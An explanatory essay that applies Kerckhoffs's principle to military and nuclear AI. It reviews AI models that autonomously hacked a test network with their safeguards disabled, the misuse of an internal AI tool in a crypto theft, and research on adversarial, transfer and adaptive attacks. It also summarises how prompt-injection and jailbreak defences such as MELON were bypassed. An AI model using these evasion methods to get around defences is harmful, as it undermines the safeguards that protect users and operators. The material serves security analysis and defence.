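Breaking into a well-defended network has usually required a skilled team. Results from late 2026 suggest that AI can now do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it spent five months building with a security firm. The network followed many recommended practices for cyber defence and, unlike AISI's earlier test networks, had no weakness planted for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

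Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but typically took almost three times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra.

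The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking, a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. It was also a company network, not a model of NC3. Still, a state planning an attack on a nuclear system would not use a model with its safeguards on. It might not need an American company's model either. Freely downloadable models lagged the leading ones at hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and AISI found earlier in 2026 that the gap had narrowed, though it cautioned that they might not match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability.

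Other evidence is more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on real software and hardware. It solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but that none of them exploited a new weakness. So far, most attackers seem to be using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply. That still matters for nuclear systems, because their smaller suppliers may be protected mainly by attackers' lack of time to examine them all.

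An intruder can also use an AI system inside a network to reach other computers. In October 2026 hackers stole $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the company's account. In June an employee downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance discovered this and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team that managed its digital wallets. In September a second engineer, who was job hunting, interviewed with a fictitious company and downloaded malicious code. The hackers then used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later they began moving the money. Binance noticed the large transfers but needed nearly four hours to stop them all. The FBI blamed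 a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Binance's report does not establish how much the AI tool contributed, and a determined group might have succeeded without it. But an internal assistant is useful because it can access many systems for employees, and an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may gain that access. The same is true of military software that gathers intelligence from scores of sources. If that software can also change settings or run code on those systems, a break-in at one computer can spread much further.

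### How likely is theft from a nuclear system?

Isolation from the internet is probably a nuclear system's strongest protection. Two breaches at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American warhead stockpile, offer some support for this. Hackers got into its networks through a SolarWinds software update in 2020, and again in July 2025 through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software. Its parent, the Department of Energy, said that the first intrusion was confined to business networks and that the second affected very few systems. There is no public evidence that the hackers obtained classified information either time. The department has an obvious interest in reporting limited damage, but its accounts are consistent with isolation having worked.

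Isolating a system from the internet can fail to protect it, because people still have to move data in and out. In 2008 malicious software spread from a flash drive to classified and unclassified computers at US Central Command. The Stuxnet worm also reached a plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. An isolated warning system would still need software updates, new training data and repairs, all of which come from outside.

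Spies have been getting past such barriers for decades. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold Moscow documents on American strategy for nuclear war. Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer in the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, smuggled secrets about submarine reactors out of his workplace a few pages at a time over several years. He then tried to sell them to a foreign state, but the buyer turned out to be the FBI.

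These cases cannot give a reliable probability, because nobody knows how many spies were never caught or how many secrets stayed safe. But the risk adds up over time, and nuclear systems often remain in service for decades. To use invented rates, if the chance of losing a copy were 2 per cent a year, the chance of losing at least one in 30 years would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. At half a per cent a year, it would still be 14 per cent. Replacing the model regularly would make an old copy less useful, but an owner would have to believe the annual risk was very low to plan on the algorithm staying secret throughout the system's life.

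The owner may also learn of a theft too late to do much about it. Fuchs passed on the bomb design in 1945 and confessed in 1950, after the Soviet test. Hanssen first sold secrets in 1979, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001.

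## What is Kerckhoffs's principle, and how did military cryptography come to rely on it?

Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it, including its algorithm, except the key, a small secret that can be replaced. It is named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris who published an article on military ciphers in 1883.

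### Too many copies of the codebook

For centuries, messengers carried most ciphered letters between a few trusted people. Guillot (2013) explains in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire* that the telegraph let an army exchange messages constantly among many commanders, so the army had to protect a whole communication system and not just single letters. One French general wanted every regimental commander and every head of a column or post to have a cipher.

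The French army was using a code dictionary, a book for replacing words and phrases with groups of numbers or letters. It gave no protection once the enemy had a copy. In *La cryptographie militaire*, Kerckhoffs called this need for secrecy the main defect of existing systems. Even without corrupt clerks, he wrote, if too many people carried a secret system, the army could lose it in any battle that one of them fought in. In practice, only commanders-in-chief could have it. Kerckhoffs also wrote that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help retake two towns.

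### What Kerckhoffs asked for

Kerckhoffs set six requirements for a cipher that many officers would share indefinitely:

1. The system must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without inconvenience.
3. Users must be able to share and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work by telegraph.
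5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, dictionaries or machines, not the key. He wanted the army to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked. Officers who had studied codebreaking would also avoid mistakes that reveal the key of a good cipher.

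Some experts argued that a weaker cipher would do, because orders in the field matter for only three or four hours and an army can always change its key. Kerckhoffs replied that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it can matter for much longer, and that an enemy who breaks one message can immediately read all the others in the same key. He considered changeable keys essential, but warned against relying on frequent changes during a long campaign. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes American codes and breaks foreign ones, later accepted part of the experts' argument. Boak (1973), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, told its trainees that a code for directing artillery fire might need to last only minutes or hours, while some top-secret messages needed protection for centuries.

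The modern wording of the principle goes further than Kerckhoffs did. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) says that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Kerckhoffs required a system to stay secure if captured, which does not oblige its owner to publish it. Guillot makes the same point and finds a contradiction in the second part of Kerckhoffs's article, where Kerckhoffs announced a new cipher that needed no secrecy, then said that propriety prevented him from saying more about it.

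### How a key works

Suppose an army moves each letter of a message forward in the alphabet by the digits of a key, repeating the key as needed. With the key 314, ATTACK becomes DUXDDO, because A moves three places to D, T moves one place to U, the next T moves four places to X, and so on. An enemy who captures the instructions still has to find the key. If headquarters changes the key to 275 the next morning, ATTACK becomes CAYCJP, and the old key won't decrypt it.

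If the army always shifts letters by 3, 1 and 4 and relies on nobody finding out, one stolen handbook exposes every message, including any old ones the enemy has recorded. The army then has to invent another method, test it, print thousands of handbooks and retrain everyone. Guillot sums up the principle as keeping secret whatever is easiest to change.

A good cipher needs many possible keys and a method that leaves no shortcut for finding the right one. A three-digit key has only 1,000 possible values, so an enemy could try them all. A cipher that replaces every letter according to a scrambled alphabet has 26 × 25 × … × 1 keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, and a computer trying a billion a second would need about 13 billion years to get through them. But Kerckhoffs showed how to break such a cipher by hand. In his example B was the most common letter, so he took it to be E, the most common letter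 in French. The word BOB then had to be *été*, JBJ had to be *ses*, and he could soon work out the rest.

### From cipher machines to computers

*The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015) describes how two US Army cryptologists disagreed in the 1930s about what the principle required of a machine. William Friedman had broken test messages from an earlier machine without knowing how its wheels were wired, because the wheels advanced in a regular pattern. So he wanted a replaceable punched tape to control the wheels. His assistant Frank Rowlett, who had to make the tapes, found the job nearly impossible and worried that operators would tear or reuse them. He proposed using a second set of wheels instead to produce the irregular movement.

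Friedman resisted for months, arguing that a machine that determined its own movements violated Kerckhoffs's second requirement. He gave in after Rowlett threatened to take the idea to his superiors. They went on to develop SIGABA, which, according to Mucklow, was the most secure cipher machine of the Second World War. Rowlett's idea was compatible with the principle because operators could still choose the wheels and change their order and starting positions. Those settings were the key, and it did not matter that they were inside the machine.

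In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon based his theory of ciphers on the assumption that the enemy knows the system. He considered this pessimistic and therefore safe, but also realistic in the long run, since enemies tend to find out. Shannon also proved that a cipher can be mathematically unbreakable under this assumption. In a one-time pad, the sender shifts each letter by its own random amount and never reuses the key. An enemy who intercepts CAYCJP learns only the message's length, because for every six-letter word there is a key that turns it into CAYCJP. Kerckhoffs had thought that no cipher could be mathematically unbreakable if the enemy knew the method. He was right about ciphers with keys short enough to remember, because an unbreakable cipher needs a key at least as long as all the text it protects.

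The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder extended the idea from ciphers to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it open design. They wrote that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. Reviewers can then examine the design without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret, which was Kerckhoffs's original point about armies.

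### The *Pueblo* and the Walker spy ring

On 23 January 1968 North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American spy ship carrying cipher machines. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) cites an NSA estimate that the capture compromised up to 80 per cent of the ship's 539 classified documents and pieces of equipment. The crew had destroyed only 5 per cent of the electronic gear beyond repair or use.

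The NSA had planned for such a loss. According to the NSA's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, a memo from soon after the capture, all the cipher machines on board needed a key, either a list of settings or a punched card, which operators changed at least once a day. On 24 January the NSA told other users to stop using the compromised systems, and by 1 March it had replaced all the reserve keys. An army can change a key in a day if the next one is already in place, but replacing the stock of future keys took more than five weeks.

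The NSA's memo concluded that, at worst, the enemy could read the few messages to and from the *Pueblo*. This was too optimistic, because any old keys left on the ship could also have unlocked earlier American messages if the Soviet Union had recorded them. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969) devotes a separate section to such keys. The NSA also assumed that the new keys would stay secret.

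John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, began selling keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967. His spy ring, which came to include his brother, his son and a friend, lasted until 1985. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) quotes a thesis by Army major Laura Heath on the system that carried the Navy's operational orders to ships at sea. Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the Navy's checks could not have detected illicit copying even in theory.

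Former KGB officers have said that North Korea let Soviet specialists examine the *Pueblo*'s machines. With the machines alone, the specialists could have looked for weaknesses in American ciphers, but they could not have read messages in the new keys unless they found a serious one. Walker's keys would have been useless without a machine, although Soviet engineers might have managed to build a copy from technical manuals. With both the machines and the keys, the Soviets could read messages almost as easily as the Navy could. Some writers suspect that Moscow wanted the ship seized for this purpose, but there is no firm public evidence of that.

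The principle limited the damage from the captured machines, but it could not protect messages once Walker supplied the keys. It moves the problem of too many copies from the machine to the key. *History COMSEC II*, a set of NSA lectures from 1981, reports that the agency was generally comfortable with 250 to 400 holders of the same key but had tolerated one network with 5,945 copies. If each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of losing or selling a key, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33 per cent, with 400 holders, and 99.7 per cent with 5,945. The 0.1 per cent rate is invented, but the calculation explains why the NSA wanted larger networks to change their keys more often.

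### Codes and locks on nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons also rely on keys. The outline of how an American President orders a nuclear strike is public. One set of codes confirms the President's identity. The order also contains codes that launch crews check against codes kept in a safe. Someone who knew the whole procedure still could not send a valid order without the current codes, which officials can replace if they suspect a leak.

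Many American nuclear weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO countries in Europe. American troops kept custody of the warheads there, but allied forces held some of the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them. Later versions of the lock shut down after a few wrong attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten guesses, a thief who knows exactly how it works but not the code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. A thief with enough time could instead try to take the weapon apart, so designers put the lock deep inside, where it is hard to bypass.

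A launch lock is useless if everybody knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied using such a code. Even a secret code only proves that an order comes from someone with the authority to give it. If the President orders retaliation because an adversary has made the warning system report a false attack, the codes will be valid and the order will go through.

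### Why the NSA kept its algorithms secret

Although the NSA designed its machines on the assumption that an enemy would eventually get one, it kept many of their designs secret. NSA lecturers argued in 1981 that an enemy might not get a machine for years, and that if one or two countries did get it, the other 160 or so would not necessarily have it too. Secrecy also slows codebreaking, which is the most attractive way to attack a cipher because it usually takes only intercepted messages and avoids the risk of recruiting a spy. The NSA knew this from experience, because Soviet secrecy had delayed its reading of some messages and prevented it from reading others.

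Secrecy also made people more careful. When the NSA issued two new devices without classifying them, users lost chips and whole machines within months and demonstrated the equipment to boy scouts and wives' clubs. At a 1974 exercise in Europe, counter-intelligence teams tested how easily they could get at Army equipment. They acquired dozens of radios, some with the jeeps that carried them, but got substantial access to only one of the classified cipher devices. The Air Force did worse. The teams succeeded at three bases in a row before a custodian became suspicious.

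Kerckhoffs's complaint that secrecy limits a cipher's use still applied. Troops in Vietnam often did not use their voice-cipher devices, and by the 1970s this experience had put the NSA under strong pressure to relax its rules. The agency also had a reason for secrecy that Kerckhoffs, who was happy for neighbours to copy a good cipher, did not share. After the *Pueblo*'s capture, the NSA worried that the machines might prompt the Soviet Union or North Korea to improve their own ciphers, making their messages harder to read.

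The principle therefore allows a secret design, as long as the system would stay secure if the design became known. Publishing the design, however, means that many more people look for mistakes. In 2000 the US standards agency chose a cipher by two Belgian researchers after a public competition in which cryptographers from many countries tried to break the entries. Three years later the US government approved it, with sufficiently long keys, for top-secret information.

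### When everything depends on the key

If an algorithm is public, its security depends entirely on how hard the key is to find. RSA, a widely used cipher first published in 1977, relies on the difficulty of factoring, which here means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number. The user publishes the product of two large primes and keeps the primes secret. Anyone can work out that 3,233 is 53 times 61, but factoring a product with hundreds of digits is extremely slow.

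In February 2020 a team of researchers set a record by factoring an RSA challenge number of 829 bits, or 250 decimal digits. They used open-source software and the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that this record was broken twice in September 2026, both times with the help of AI coding agents. Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September, using Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

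Each of these records made a known kind of attack practical against a longer key, rather than exposing a new flaw in RSA, and users can respond by choosing a still longer key. By the usual rough formula for the best published method, a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit number, and a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much. But a longer key does not protect messages that an enemy has already recorded, and a much faster way of factoring could threaten every RSA user at once.

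### How RAND applied the principle to nuclear AI

Geist and Lohn applied the principle to nuclear AI in their 2018 RAND study, while considering whether a state might share its decision-support algorithm with an adversary. Citing Kerckhoffs, they wrote that it is good practice in any case to try to design an AI that would remain secure even if an enemy got the algorithm, because "it is dangerous to presume that an adversary would be unable to obtain it".

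Geist and Lohn recommend trying to design AI that stays secure if its algorithm is stolen, but they do not claim that anyone has done this or knows how to. Their advice does not require a state to publish its algorithm. They also do not say what would serve as the key, which matters because a trained model may not have one.

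## What does a stolen model give an attacker, and does machine learning have anything like a key?

Anyone with a stolen model's weights and code can run it as the owner does, whereas a captured cipher machine also needs a key. How much a thief gains depends on what an attacker could already do without the copy, which for some purposes is quite a lot.

### Attacks with and without the weights

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker does not. Some black-box attackers can still give the model inputs and see its answers, as customers of a commercial AI service can. A foreign adversary could rarely do this with a nuclear warning system.

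An attacker who has the weights can see exactly how to change an input. In the earlier example of a model that finds missile launchers from 1,000 features of a satellite image, the thief can see from the sign of each weight whether to raise or lower that feature. An attacker who can only query the model could change one feature at a time and watch the score, which takes 1,001 queries, one for the original image and one for each feature. Better search methods need fewer queries. An attacker who cannot query the model at all has to guess.

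A copy also makes rare errors easier to find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that fails on one random input in a billion. An owner who tests it on a million random inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A thief can instead use the model's gradient to search for inputs on which it does badly.

### Rehearsal

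An attacker with a copy of the model can also test ways to fool it. Suppose the attacker has 500 ideas for disguising a launcher, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of working. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is 99.3 per cent. The attacker can try all 500 on the copy in an afternoon without the victim seeing anything.

Without a copy of the model, the state has to test each disguise by putting a disguised launcher where the rival's satellites will photograph it, and the rival may notice. If each trial has a 1 per cent chance of working, and each failed trial has a 5 per cent chance of alerting the rival, the chance of finding a disguise that works before the rival notices is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 per cent. The real chance is lower, because the state usually cannot tell whether a trial has worked.

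The figure of 99.3 per cent is also too high. It holds only if the 500 ideas succeed or fail independently, but 500 versions of the same camouflage net might all fail for the same reason. A copy of the model does not reproduce the weather or the rival's cameras, so a disguise that works on the copy may fail outdoors, as the printed patches on the Jeep did at higher altitudes. A state can make its tests more realistic by photographing its own disguised launchers from its own satellites and running the copy on those pictures.

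### Attacks that need no copy

An adversarial input made against one model often fools another, which is called transfer. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, called a surrogate, uses its gradients to craft an input, and then tries that input on the real target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines this kind of attack strictly, as one in which the attacker sends no queries to the target. Such attacks can work because models that learn the same task from similar examples tend to rely on similar features.

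Geist and Lohn wrote that even a well-protected AI can be vulnerable to manipulated inputs, citing *Transferability in Machine Learning*, a 2016 paper by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow. The three researchers trained surrogates to imitate digit-reading models hosted by Amazon and Google, using about 800 queries to each service. Inputs made against the surrogates fooled Amazon's model 96 per cent of the time and Google's 89 per cent. This was easier than attacking a closed military system, because the researchers could see the targets' answers while they built the surrogates.

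More recent measurements don't rely on those answers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) tested nine attacks on 181 image-recognition models, some of them protected against adversarial inputs. The attacks worked best when the surrogate and the target were both protected or both unprotected. Against unprotected models, unprotected surrogates cut accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best protected surrogate on one set of images, and by 25 points more on another. Against protected models, protected surrogates did better, but only by about 5 and 2 points. An attacker who wrongly assumes that a model is protected can therefore end up with a much weaker attack. But a nuclear warning model probably would be protected, and a rival would probably assume so, which makes it less valuable to keep the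 protection secret.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied defences that clean an image before the model sees it, by blurring it, compressing it or having an image generator redraw it. They designed attacks against a system with one cleaning method and tested them on systems with others. The attacks succeeded 80.4 per cent of the time on average, while changing no pixel by more than 4 of its 255 brightness levels. However, all the systems used the same image-recognition model, so the attacker lacked only the target's cleaning method.

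In these results, both studies counted any wrong answer as a success. Making an unseen model give one particular wrong answer is much harder. When Wang and colleagues required this with equally small changes, most attacks had a success rate of nearly zero. A stolen copy would therefore be more help to a state that wants to fake a missile attack, which requires one specific answer, than to a state that wants to hide a launcher, which requires only that the model answer something other than "launcher".

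Attacks also transfer less well when the target works differently from the surrogate. Adesina and colleagues note that attacks designed for radio models that examine how a signal changes over time do not necessarily fool models that examine its frequencies. Most published experiments also favour the attacker, because the surrogate and the target are trained on the same public images. A rival has no access to classified radar tracks, though it could start from the same public model if the owner had adapted one.

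How much protection secrecy gives depends on what the attacker wants to do. Suppose an attack designed on a surrogate has a 50 per cent chance of working on the real system. A state that disguised 100 launchers in varied ways could expect to hide about 50 of them, which is well worth the effort. A state planning a surprise attack would have an even chance of setting off the warning system it meant to blind and provoking retaliation. Secrecy therefore does fairly little to stop a state from hiding launchers from a targeting system, but considerably more to prevent a single, carefully timed deception of a warning system.

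### Defences that relied on ignorance

Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against adversarial inputs. Many looked strong until somebody tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with that defence in mind.

Suppose the owner of the 1,000-feature model rounds every feature to one decimal place before the model processes it. A very small change to a feature now usually has no effect on the total, so the gradient is zero and the fast gradient sign method doesn't give a direction for moving the features. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when working out the directions, then move every feature by 0.1 as before. A feature of 0.43 becomes 0.33, which rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.4. The total still falls by 1.0, and the model still misses the launcher.

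In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven worked this way, by hiding or distorting the gradient. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences. Many of their developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not hard enough. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

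Defences for language models have also failed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (requests worded to make a model break its safety rules). They broke all 12, most of them with success rates above 90 per cent. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually because they had tested with a fixed list of old attacks or with generic methods not tailored to the defence.

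One of the 12 defences repeats the user's request after any text from outsiders, to help the model keep following it. Known attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1 per cent of the time. An automated search, which kept the most promising attacks and used a language model to vary them, succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time. One successful attack presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required. On a selection of the tests, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded every time.

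Attacks on a defence called MELON give a rough measure of how much secrecy helps. MELON runs the language model twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a hidden dummy request to summarise it. If the model tries to take the same action both times, such as sending an email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The search got past MELON 76 per cent of the time without information about how MELON worked. With full information, the search found a way to tell the model to ignore the planted instruction when its only task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95 per cent.

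Even at 76 per cent, though, the attacker could try attacks on the defended system and see the results, which an outsider could not do. Nasr and colleagues also deliberately allowed plenty of computing power. One gradient method they discuss takes 256,000 queries to write a 20-token phrase. These conditions are closer to those of a thief with a copy of the model than to those of a spy who plants one document and hopes that the right analyst's software reads it. The study is strong evidence that such defences fail when the attacker can test attacks beforehand, but weaker evidence about a system that nobody outside can query.

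A thief with the code may not need a team of experts to study it. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* reports that coding assistants read the code of three defences, including MELON, found their hidden prompts and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 per cent. Defences for image recognition were harder for AI agents to break. In early 2025 the best agent tested by Carlini and colleagues defeated 21 per cent of the real-world defences whose papers and code it received, and in a later version of *AutoAdvExBench* a group of agents together defeated 37 per cent. Those agents used 2025 models, which were much weaker at programming than the models of late 2026.

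### Could the weights or a threshold be the key?

A key should be small and quick to replace, and using the system should not reveal it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a fixed random number that the system adds to every output, which fails the last test. Anyone who knows what the output should have been can subtract it from the one they see to recover the number.

Like a key, the weights are secret and determine the answers. But the 200-megabyte missile-track model imagined earlier is more than ten million times the size of a modern 16-byte cipher key. To replace the weights, the owner has to train and test the model again, which could take weeks or months. New weights may not undo the damage either, because they still have to capture how rockets differ from fires, whereas a cipher key can be any random number. If the owner retrained the toy model on the same examples, it would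 end up with nearly the same weights, and a trick that worked on the old model would work on the new one.

Large networks can have quite different weights and still share weaknesses. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights, then attacked one of each pair. In a pair of small networks, slightly altered images cut the attacked network's accuracy from 90 to 17 per cent, and the same images cut its twin's from 90 to 24 per cent. In a pair of larger networks, the twin's accuracy fell less, from 94 to 50 per cent. An attack that searched for the smallest effective change ruined the larger network's accuracy but left its twin's at 88 per cent. Retraining a network from different starting weights can therefore defeat a thief's most finely tuned attacks, but cruder ones are more likely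 to keep working.

A hidden threshold is small, and an operator can change it in seconds. Suppose the toy model raises an alarm when the score passes a secret threshold between 0.5 and 0.9. A thief with the weights can avoid the alarm by lowering a rocket's score to 0.3, whatever the threshold is. Choosing from a wider range would not help the owner much, because forest fires would set off missile alarms if the threshold were near 0.1.

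*The Taboo Trap* (2018), which cites Kerckhoffs, puts the thresholds inside the network instead. Training keeps certain internal values below set limits on ordinary inputs. Adversarial inputs tend to push some of these values above the limits, which raises an alarm. The defender can change the key by choosing different values or limits. Sitatapatra extends this idea by giving each network a formula as its key. One network's rule was 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, which forbids internal values above about 0.28. Another's was 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, which allows values up to about 10.9.

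The keys in Sitatapatra helped only a little against subtle attacks. When Shumailov and colleagues repeated the slight changes on a pair of larger networks with different keys, the twin's accuracy fell to 59 per cent instead of 50, and its detector caught only about 1 per cent of the altered images. The detector caught 93 per cent when the changes were more than seven times as large. The key is also slow to replace, because the network has to learn the new limits in training. But the owner can usually trace a detected attack to the copy on which the attacker developed it, so an owner with several command posts might learn which one had lost its model.

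### Secret scrambling

Researchers have put more effort into scrambling each input with a secret key before it reaches the model. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) rearranged the pixels of small images in a secret order and trained a network on the scrambled images. An attacker who does not know the order cannot compute the right gradient for the original image. Each image had 784 pixels, so there were about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible orders. The defence did well against the standard attacks Taran and colleagues tried, but they acknowledged that anyone who saw the scrambled images could easily discover the key.

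As with the scrambled-alphabet cipher that Kerckhoffs broke by hand, a huge number of keys is no protection if there is a shortcut. AprilPyone and Kiya, in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), divided each image into blocks and used a key to shuffle the pixels within them. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, then found a way round this defence without the key. Their imagined attacker has stolen the network's weights and the training images:

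1. The attacker puts a new, untrained network in front of the stolen one, where the secret scrambling used to be.
2. The attacker trains only the new part, leaving the stolen weights alone, until the combination labels the training images correctly.
3. The attacker now knows every number in the combination, so it is possible to compute a gradient and make adversarial inputs.
4. These inputs also fool the real system, which still uses the secret scrambling.

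The defended network labelled 97 per cent of ordinary images correctly, but none of the images altered in the attack. From the stolen weights and the labelled images together, the attacker had learned enough about what the scrambling did to succeed. Modern ciphers have to withstand a comparable situation, in which the enemy has many messages along with their encrypted versions.

Rusu and colleagues also designed a stronger scrambler, called LINAC, which fits a small neural network to the colours of each image and passes that network's internal values to the main model. A secret 64-bit number, the key, controls how the fitting starts and proceeds. With 100,000 randomly guessed keys, the main model's accuracy averaged about 30 per cent and never exceeded 57 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for the right key.

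The attack that bypasses the key was more effective. It cut LINAC's accuracy to 35 per cent under one limit on the size of the changes and to 61 per cent under another. An image counted as misclassified if any of several versions of the attack fooled the model. Someone without the key could not test which version would work on the real system, and the best single version left accuracy at 44 per cent under the first limit. Undefended networks do worse than random guessing under such attacks, so the key did provide some protection.

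LINAC's key still gave much less protection than a cipher key. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence does not have cryptographic strength if a cluster of ordinary chips can beat it in 24 hours, and nobody can break a good modern cipher even in a million years. LINAC's key is also awkward to replace, because the main model is trained on images scrambled with one particular key, so changing the key means training a new model.

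### Choosing among several models

In theory, a random choice made at the moment of use is a much better key. The owner trains several models, and the computer picks one at random each time an image arrives. Each choice takes only a few bits and reveals nothing about the next. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of fresh randomness as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the defence still works when the attacker knows the probability of each choice.

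Some developers of scrambling defences have moved in this direction. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledges that adaptive attacks can get past the earlier method, and proposes using several secret scramblings in one system. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) proposes choosing at random among models with different keys, because using different keys can make attacks less likely to transfer between models, even those of the same design.

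The scheme of picking a model at random depends on the models failing on different inputs. Suppose a thief steals four models, and each of 500 possible deceptions has a 1 per cent chance of fooling any given model. If the failures are independent, each deception has a chance of 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million, of fooling all four, and the thief has only about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding one that does. But suppose a deception that fools one model has an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of the others, which is close to the average that Wang and colleagues measured for cleaning methods. Each deception then has a chance of 0.01 × 0.8³, or about 0.5 per cent, of fooling all four, and the thief has a 92 per cent chance of finding one that does. Such a deception works whichever model the computer picks, so the random choice gives no protection against it.

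Even if the four models had nothing in common, a deception that fooled one of them would work a quarter of the time. A thief with ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening the six-digit lock described earlier. To match those odds even roughly, the owner would need an enormous number of accurate models that all fail differently, and nobody knows how to make them.

### The rival supplies the inputs

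In a cipher, the sender and receiver share a secret key, and the receiver can reject any message produced without it. A warning system cannot do this, because its purpose is to interpret the actions of people who lack the key. A rival's missile carries no code to prove that it is real, so the system has to recognise it by its heat, shape and movement, all of which the rival can influence.

The owner can still use ordinary cryptographic keys inside the system. A satellite can digitally sign each image to show that nobody changed it in transit, but the signature cannot prove that the launcher in the picture is real rather than a plywood decoy. A model can also have a proper cryptographic key, as in the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed, but the attacker holds that key rather than the owner.

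A secret might nevertheless hide how the system interprets what it sees. Rusu and colleagues find convincing a theoretical argument that a model could be secure in the same way as a cipher, because an attacker would need an impossibly long time to find an adversarial input even though such inputs exist. In 2022 they said that building such a model for a practical task like image recognition was an open problem. Such a model would defeat patterns that depend on the quirks of a particular model. It would do much less against a full-size decoy with a warm engine and a working radio, which resembles a launcher whatever key the model uses.

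## Which defences still work when the attacker has the algorithm?

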